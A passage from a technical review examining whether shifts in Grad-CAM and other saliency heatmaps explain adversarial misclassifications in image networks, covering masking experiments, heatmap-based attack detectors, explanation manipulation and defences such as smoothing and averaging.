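A heatmap can shift while the prediction stays correct. A network can also make a mistake without a clear shift, as happened with many of the DeepFool attacks in Lorenz and colleagues' experiments. These cases rule out the simplest claim, that a shift always produces a mistake and every mistake comes from a shift. Relying on the wrong region could still contribute to some failures, because a cause doesn't have to produce its effect every time or be the only thing that produces it.

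A fair comparison would use successful and failed attacks on the same network at the same ε, with perturbations computed on that network. It would compute heatmaps for both the true and the wrong class, and include random noise of equal size. Wu and colleagues found that heatmaps moved further when attacks succeeded, which is probably the best evidence of this kind that a shifted heatmap explains a wrong prediction. But even at equal ε, a successful attack may disturb the network more in every respect, and the larger heatmap shift could be just one result of that.

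To separate a cause from a symptom, researchers have to intervene on the newly highlighted region. In a ResNet, part of this is simple arithmetic with Setpal and Liu's ContrastiveCAM for the wrong class against the true one. Leaving out any constants, the wrong class wins if the values add up to more than zero. Compare a clean image with two possible attacks on it:

$$\text{clean}=\begin{pmatrix}-4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{attack 1}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{attack 2}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

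Both attacks raise the total from its clean value of −4 to 2, and both create new evidence for the wrong class in the bottom-right cell. Restoring that cell's clean value lowers the total for the first attack to −1, which corrects the prediction. For the second attack, the total falls only to 1.5 and the prediction stays wrong. The new region contributes to the total in both cases, but only the first attack depends on it to change the prediction.

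This calculation stops at the last feature maps, so researchers should also restore the clean pixels in the highlighted region and in control regions. They can also do the reverse, adding the perturbation to only the highlighted region of the clean photograph to see whether that is enough to fool the network.

### Experiments that change the highlighted region

Gu and Tresp tried a version of the pixel test on images from the Carlini–Wagner attack. They disturbed the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest for the wrong prediction and remeasured accuracy. Accuracy partly recovered, and it recovered more with their corrected heatmaps than with the others. Disturbing too many pixels lowered accuracy again because it also destroyed the object.

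The comparison between heatmaps is useful because the same number of pixels was used for each. However, Gu and Tresp describe no control with randomly chosen pixels. An attack that minimizes the change to an image may leave it only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, where many kinds of disturbance would push it back.

Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, masked the features with the highest integrated-gradients scores, a few at a time. Predictions for ordinary images stayed the same, but predictions for images attacked with DeepFool, FGSM, Carlini–Wagner or PGD changed. The difference was larger for attacks that could be carried out with physical objects. This is consistent with the wrong prediction depending on a small set of highlighted features, but also with predictions for attacked images being fragile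 whichever features are masked.

Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*. Their attack adds a second object to the background, such as a castle behind a teapot, then alters the image with a generative model until a ResNet-50 gives the answer the attacker wants. To see how much the added object mattered, they painted its visible part white and left the main object untouched.

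They could do this for 1,163 images. The score for the attacker's class fell in 1,143 of them (98.3%), and it tended to fall further when they covered more of the object. Of 1,130 attacks that had succeeded, 597 (52.8%) no longer produced the attacker's class. The rate was 54.6% when the added object belonged to the attacker's class and 51.0% when it was something else, such as a minivan in an attack towards "ambulance".

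The added region mattered in about half of the successful attacks, while the other 533 still succeeded without it. The 52.8% is hard to attribute to the object alone, because Jiang and colleagues report no control with an equally large white patch somewhere else. They also located the object by hand instead of using the heatmap, so the experiment is better evidence about the region's effect than about Grad-CAM's ability to find it. These attacks have a specific location because they add a visible object, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by an equal amount.

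Researchers can also intervene during training. If networks fail because they rely on the wrong regions, hiding those regions in the training images should make the networks more robust. Wang and colleagues tried this with three kinds of mask based on Grad-CAM. The first keeps only the areas that score above 80% of the heatmap's average, the second blurs the less important areas, and the third hides areas that a small network highlights but a stronger ResNet-50 does not.

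The third mask comes closest to removing misplaced reliance, and its effect was small. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under FGSM by between 0.1 and 2.1 percentage points, for example from 28.26% to 30.37% at ε = 0.01. Under PGD, accuracy was zero with or without the mask at ε = 0.02 and above.

Under attack, the network trained on blurred images seems to have been guessing rather than recognising images. At ε = 0.1, it kept 9.89% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, against 0% for the original network, but guessing also scores 10% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy stayed between 9.3% and 10.5% at every attack strength. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was around 1%, which is what guessing would score with a hundred classes.

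The results suggest that choosing training regions by heatmap gives far less protection than adversarial training. They don't settle the causal question, because Wang and colleagues didn't report whether the retrained networks' heatmaps shifted less under attack.

### Grad-CAM in recent attack papers

Recent papers differ in how much they infer from a shifted heatmap. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) show heatmaps for photographs of a fire, a flood and a traffic accident at increasing attack strengths. The heatmap for the fire gradually moves from the flames and smoke to areas without fire, and the other two also move away from the relevant features. Lee and colleagues use the pictures to illustrate how attacks shift heatmaps towards irrelevant features, and to motivate a more robust network. They don't discuss the target class in that illustration.

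Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *STROKE*. Their attack draws thin coloured rectangles over about 2% of the image and needs only the network's output probabilities. For a few examples, they show the Grad-CAM heatmap of the clean image next to the heatmap for the new, wrong prediction. The second often highlights a different region. They call this a qualitative check and write only that the rectangles can influence the network's attention patterns. Even this claim needs some care, because the two heatmaps are for different classes and might have differed without any rectangles.

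Jiang and colleagues make the most limited claim. They use Grad-CAM to show where the evidence for the attacker's class is, and state that it doesn't establish causal contribution. One of their examples shows why. They tried to get a photograph of a cat, with a minivan in the background, classified as "ambulance". One version of the attack succeeded, giving "ambulance" a probability of 97.8%, and its heatmap for that class was brightest on the minivan. Another version left "ambulance" in third place, but its heatmap for that class was also concentrated on the minivan. The evidence was in much the same place both times, but only the successful attack produced enough of it to beat the other classes.

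### Detecting attacks from heatmaps

Heatmaps can help detect attacks even if the shift is unrelated to why the attacks work, because a detector only needs heatmaps of attacked images to differ from those of ordinary images.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a classifier to recognise attacked images from the image and its saliency map together. It performed well, and detectors trained on strong attacks also worked on weak ones. They reasoned that a network with a wrong output always shows wrong saliency. The PGD heatmaps from Kotyan and Vargas contradict that, but a detector can still be useful if the difference is common.

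Other detectors rely on different signs. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) builds on the observation that Grad-CAM usually centres on the main object in an ordinary image but may centre elsewhere in an attacked one. *ML-LOO* (2019) uses the finding that attributions change when an attack leaves an image close to the decision boundary. For attacks that instead produce very confident wrong answers, it uses the network's middle layers, which still contain signs of uncertainty. It outperformed earlier detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jha and colleagues propose using the instability they found under masking as a sign of an attack.

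Choosing the target class is less of a problem for detection than for explanation. A deployed detector receives one image, without a clean copy or a correct label, so the predicted class is the natural choice. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) computes its gradient maps for that class. Even if a map looks unusual only because the network has switched to a class that doesn't fit the image, the detector can still use it.

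A heatmap feature can help detect attacks without explaining wrong predictions. Suppose a detector using such a feature raises an alarm for 5% of clean images, 90% of successful attacks and 90% of failed ones. It separates attacked images from clean ones well, but its alarms don't predict which attacks will fool the network, so the feature can't explain the mistakes. To support an explanation, the feature would have to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones at the same strength, and changing the highlighted region would have to change the outcome.

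Even a detector this good would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand were an attack, it would raise about 55 false alarms for every attack it detected.

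## Whether heatmaps can change while predictions stay the same

A small change to an image can move its heatmap without changing the network's prediction. A large average shift in a measure like MOD could therefore come from images that the network still classifies correctly. Selvaraju and colleagues found the reverse in the airliner test, where the prediction changed but the heatmaps for the original classes stayed on the animals.

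### Same answer, different heatmap

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tried to change the heatmaps for 512 ImageNet photographs without changing the predictions. SqueezeNet, a small network, had classified all the photographs correctly. They limited how far any pixel could change and kept only altered images with the original prediction. In one version they tried to lower the importance of the highest-ranked pixels, and in another to move the heatmap's centre of gravity as far as possible. Both versions worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference image. The network's confidence barely changed. In a third version, the heatmap for a trailer truck moved to a cloud above it.

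Random noise was enough to disturb these heatmaps. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the 0–255 scale, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. In a 224 × 224 image, two random sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by about 2%. The deliberate changes disturbed the heatmaps far more than the noise did.

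In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose what the new heatmap should look like. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap resembled that of a cat photograph. They tested six saliency methods on VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images for each, and the new heatmaps closely matched the chosen ones. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the network's whole output was only about 0.001, so a drop in the network's confidence cannot explain the new heatmaps. The method gave comparable results on three other convolutional networks and on CIFAR-10.

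### Why the gradient can jump

A network with ReLU units is made of many linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece but can jump at the border between two of them. The smallest example has two pixels and a score equal to the larger one:

$$S(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

If the pixels are 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.51 and depends only on the first pixel, so the gradient map is (1, 0). Changing each pixel by 0.01 gives 0.50 and 0.51. The score is still 0.51, but the map is now (0, 1), with all the importance moved to the second pixel.

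Both maps are correct, because each one shows which pixel would change the score at that point. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise argue about their own results that the saliency methods work as intended and the fragility is in the network. Still, neither map is much help to a reader who wants to know what the network generally relies on.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Consider all the images that give exactly the same score. They form a surface, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For a network whose corners have been rounded off, they prove that

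$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\le\beta\,C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d_g$ is the distance between two images along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's largest curvature nearby. The number $\beta$ sets how sharp the rounded corners are, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. An ordinary ReLU network has true corners, which correspond to infinite $\beta$, so the theorem sets no limit on how far its gradient can turn.

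One possible remedy is to compute the heatmap on a smoothed copy of the network. In the two-pixel example, smoothing with $\beta=1$ makes the two maps almost identical, at (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025). Dombrowski and colleagues found that smoothing restored the original heatmaps for all the methods they tested, and that attacks aimed directly at the smoothed heatmaps were much less effective. However, the heatmap then describes a slightly different network, whose score in the example is 1.20 instead of 0.51.

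Corners are only part of the reason a change too small to see has so much effect. Ghorbani and colleagues add that tiny changes to an image's many pixels can add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of adversarial examples. Using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a smoothed network, Ghorbani and colleagues also found that the direction that changes the heatmap fastest was roughly at right angles to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. This would explain why it is possible to change either the heatmap or the prediction without changing the other.

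### How far this applies to Grad-CAM

Neither experiment included Grad-CAM, which may well be steadier. It averages the gradients over each feature map, which should cancel some of the jumps. In a ResNet, only one linear layer follows the pooled feature maps, so the gradients at the last convolutional layer don't jump at all.

The feature maps themselves can still change, however. Before ReLU and rescaling, the cells of a ResNet's heatmap add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a fixed scale. Keeping the score the same therefore fixes only their total. A change to the image could have this effect:

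$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The total is 4 in both cases, but the peak has moved to the opposite corner and NISSIM is 0.33. VGG16 has less protection because several layers with ReLU units follow its last feature maps, so its gradients can also change abruptly.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks on each of three sets of medical images. They then looked for changes to the images that disturbed the Grad-CAM heatmap without changing the predicted class. No pixel could change by more than 2/255, or about 0.008. They used 100 images for each combination of network and image set, and reported the average SSIM between the heatmaps before and after the change. The table converts those averages to NISSIM, which makes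 them MOD values.

| Network | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.295 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| VGG16 | 0.305 | 0.255 | 0.330 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.335 | 0.200 | 0.175 |

The mean of the twelve values is 0.267. In the face-recognition experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues found a mean MOD of 0.251 at their strongest attack. That attack was more than ten times as strong as the changes that produced the twelve values, and it caused one network to misclassify three quarters of the faces. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two experiments used different images and the changes targeted the heatmaps in one and the predictions in the other. Still, there is little doubt that a MOD of this size can occur without any prediction changing.

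VGG16's heatmaps also changed more than ResNet50's on all three image sets, though only slightly more on the retinal scans. Repetto and colleagues computed each network's perturbations on that network, so their result supports the suspicion that VGG16 looked stable in the face-recognition experiment partly because the perturbations there came from ResNet50.

Whether Grad-CAM is steadier than plain gradients depends on the score. Grad-CAM was steadier by SSIM in 11 of the 12 combinations. But plain gradients were steadier in 11 of the 12 when Repetto and colleagues blurred each heatmap, converted it to shares of the total importance and compared the shares. This may be because gradient maps spread importance over so much of the image that two of them look alike once blurred, even if their details differ.

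Their experiment kept the predicted class the same but not the exact probabilities, so some heatmaps may have changed along with the network's confidence. Dombrowski and colleagues used a stricter condition, which would be worth testing with Grad-CAM.

Ordinary changes in image quality can also alter heatmaps while barely affecting accuracy. When Repetto and colleagues lowered the contrast of the skin photographs, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The Grad-CAM heatmaps of three networks hardly changed, with a NISSIM between 0.04 and 0.07, but ConvNeXt's reached 0.20. A hospital that monitored its network's average heatmap shift might therefore mistake the effect of a new camera for a network failure.

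### Heatmaps based on score differences

Networks can also be trained to give misleading heatmaps with little or no loss of accuracy. *DiffGradCAM* proposes to resist this by explaining a difference between class scores, as ContrastiveCAM does. In its most reliable version, the difference is

$$\Delta^c=y^c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne c}y^j$$

If three classes give one channel weights of 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, adding 2 to all three weights leaves the predictions unchanged but raises Grad-CAM's weight for the first class from 0.5 to 2.5. The difference between that weight and the mean of the other two stays at 0.75, so using this difference instead could help.

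The paper tested this on four networks by computing heatmaps for 5,000 ImageNet photographs before and after training meant to mislead. The table shows the mean squared difference between the two heatmaps, so lower numbers mean more resistance. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights positions separately within each feature map.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
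| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| Grad-CAM on the score difference | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| Grad-CAM++ on the score difference | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.144 |

For Grad-CAM, using the difference cut the change by 55% to 84% on three networks but didn't help on ConvNeXt. On untouched networks, the new heatmaps were almost identical to Grad-CAM's, so switching has little downside. But plain Grad-CAM++ did about as well without subtraction. The tests also don't include networks trained to mislead the new heatmap itself, as a well-informed attacker would try to do.

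Score differences offer no obvious protection against changes to the image. If all the class scores stay the same, so do their differences, but the evidence can still move from one cell to another, as in the ResNet example.

### Averaging several methods on one image

Another defence is to compute several heatmaps of the same image with different saliency methods and average them. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, scale each heatmap so that its values add up to 1, then take the unweighted mean. They expected this to help because a change that disturbs one method often affects another much less. For instance, an image altered to mislead guided backpropagation usually misled layer-wise relevance propagation much less.

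One experiment tested an average of heatmaps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, using a VGG16 and 100 images. The attacker was assumed to know the network and which methods went into the average, and tried to make the heatmap resemble that of another image, the target. The attack raised the averaged heatmap's correlation with the target heatmap by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. It raised the overlap between the top 10% of pixels in the two heatmaps by 0.24, compared with 0.40 to 0.49 for single methods.

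The average is harder to manipulate, but an attacker can still change it. In a second test, the attacker tried to erase all importance from a square in the middle of the image. The average kept 14% of the original importance there, while the individual methods kept between 1% and 6%. Rieger and Hansen left out Grad-CAM because they focused on methods already known to be vulnerable, so the results don't show how much Grad-CAM would gain. Their longer paper, *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), includes Grad-CAM in the average, but for tests of faithfulness on unattacked images. In those tests, the average matched or beat every individual method on all five ImageNet networks, often by a small margin.

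Their mathematical argument also shows the limit of the defence. If $\hat E$ is the true explanation, $E_j$ the heatmap from method $j$, and $\bar E$ the average of $J$ heatmaps, then

$$\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\hat E\rVert^2=\lVert\bar E-\hat E\rVert^2+\frac1J\sum_j\lVert E_j-\bar E\rVert^2$$

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term is the disagreement between methods, the only part that averaging removes. Suppose the true importance of a cell is 0.2 and three methods give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their mean squared error is 0.117, and the squared error of their average is 0.09. If all three methods give 0.5, the squared error is 0.09 with or without averaging.

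These methods are likely to share errors because they all pass information backwards through the same network. Stability can also be misleading, since adding the output of an edge detector would make the average harder to manipulate even though the detector ignores the network.

Averaging over methods and averaging over images remove different errors. The earlier formula for one cell of a heatmap had a true reliance $t_i$, a systematic error and noise. With several methods, the systematic error splits into a part $s$ common to all of them and a part $b_j$ specific to method $j$:

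$$h_{ij}=t_i+s+b_j+n_{ij}$$

Averaging one method over many images leaves an error of $s+b_j$, where $s$ is the error common to all methods and $b_j$ is method $j$'s own error. Averaging many methods on one image reduces the part of $b_j$ that differs between methods. If $s=0.1$ and three methods have their own errors of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the first method is wrong by 0.3 however many images we use. Averaging all three methods reduces the error to 0.1, which is $s$, and neither kind of averaging can remove it.

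### Whether the changes cancel in a dataset average

The average heatmap can therefore shift a lot even when every prediction is correct, or stay the same when many are wrong. The first case is less likely when the changes to individual heatmaps cancel out.

Changes to individual heatmaps can't cancel out in MOD, because NISSIM is never negative. In an average of the heatmaps themselves, whether they cancel depends on where the importance moves from and to. Suppose two aligned images both have their importance on the optic disc, and changes to the images move 0.4 of it to the left edge in one and to the right edge in the other. The average heatmap shows the full loss of 0.4 at the disc, but a gain of only 0.2 at each edge. With ordinary photographs, which aren't aligned, the loss would be spread out too, unless the researchers averaged by named region.

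An attacker could distort the average heatmap by aiming for the same false heatmap on every image. Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that this would work for the methods they tested, since they could choose the target heatmap. Because every heatmap would shift towards the same target, averaging more images would make the false pattern clearer.

Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured part of this by adding the same perturbation to every image. The table shows their results for plain gradient maps of a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. Their dissimilarity score is 0 for identical maps but isn't on the same scale as NISSIM.

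| Change to the images | Mean dissimilarity | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.407 | 1.2% |
| One perturbation shared by all images | 0.598 | 5.3% |
| A separate perturbation for each image | 0.777 | 76.6% |

After subtracting the effect of noise, the shared perturbation changed the heatmaps about half as much as separate perturbations did, and it left almost 95% of the predictions unchanged. A shared perturbation designed to change predictions instead of heatmaps produced an average dissimilarity of 0.540, so this measure would be a poor guide to which kind of attack had taken place.

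These figures are averages of the size of each change, like MOD. They don't show whether the maps moved in the same direction, because one perturbation can push importance to the left in one photograph and to the right in another. To find out, let $d_i$ be the attacked heatmap of image $i$ minus the clean one, and compare the size of the average change with the average size of the changes:

$$R=\frac{\big\lVert\frac1N\sum_i d_i\big\rVert}{\frac1N\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

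If all the heatmaps change in the same way, $R$ is 1. If the changes are independent and have no common direction, $R$ is around $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.06 for 250 images. In the optic disc example, $R$ is 0.87.

A decisive test would calculate $R$ and MOD for Grad-CAM on aligned images, with the same network, target class and attack strength throughout. It would add a fourth set of images to the earlier comparison of successful attacks, failed attacks and random noise. These images would be altered so that the heatmap moves but the class scores barely change. The test should also compare the average heatmap changes, since two sets can have the same $R$ but shift importance to different places. If the successful attacks produce a pattern that the other three sets don't, and the pattern recurs on new images, a global summary could help to identify failures. If the fourth set can produce the same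 pattern without changing any predictions, the summary can't be used to distinguish a failing network from a working one.
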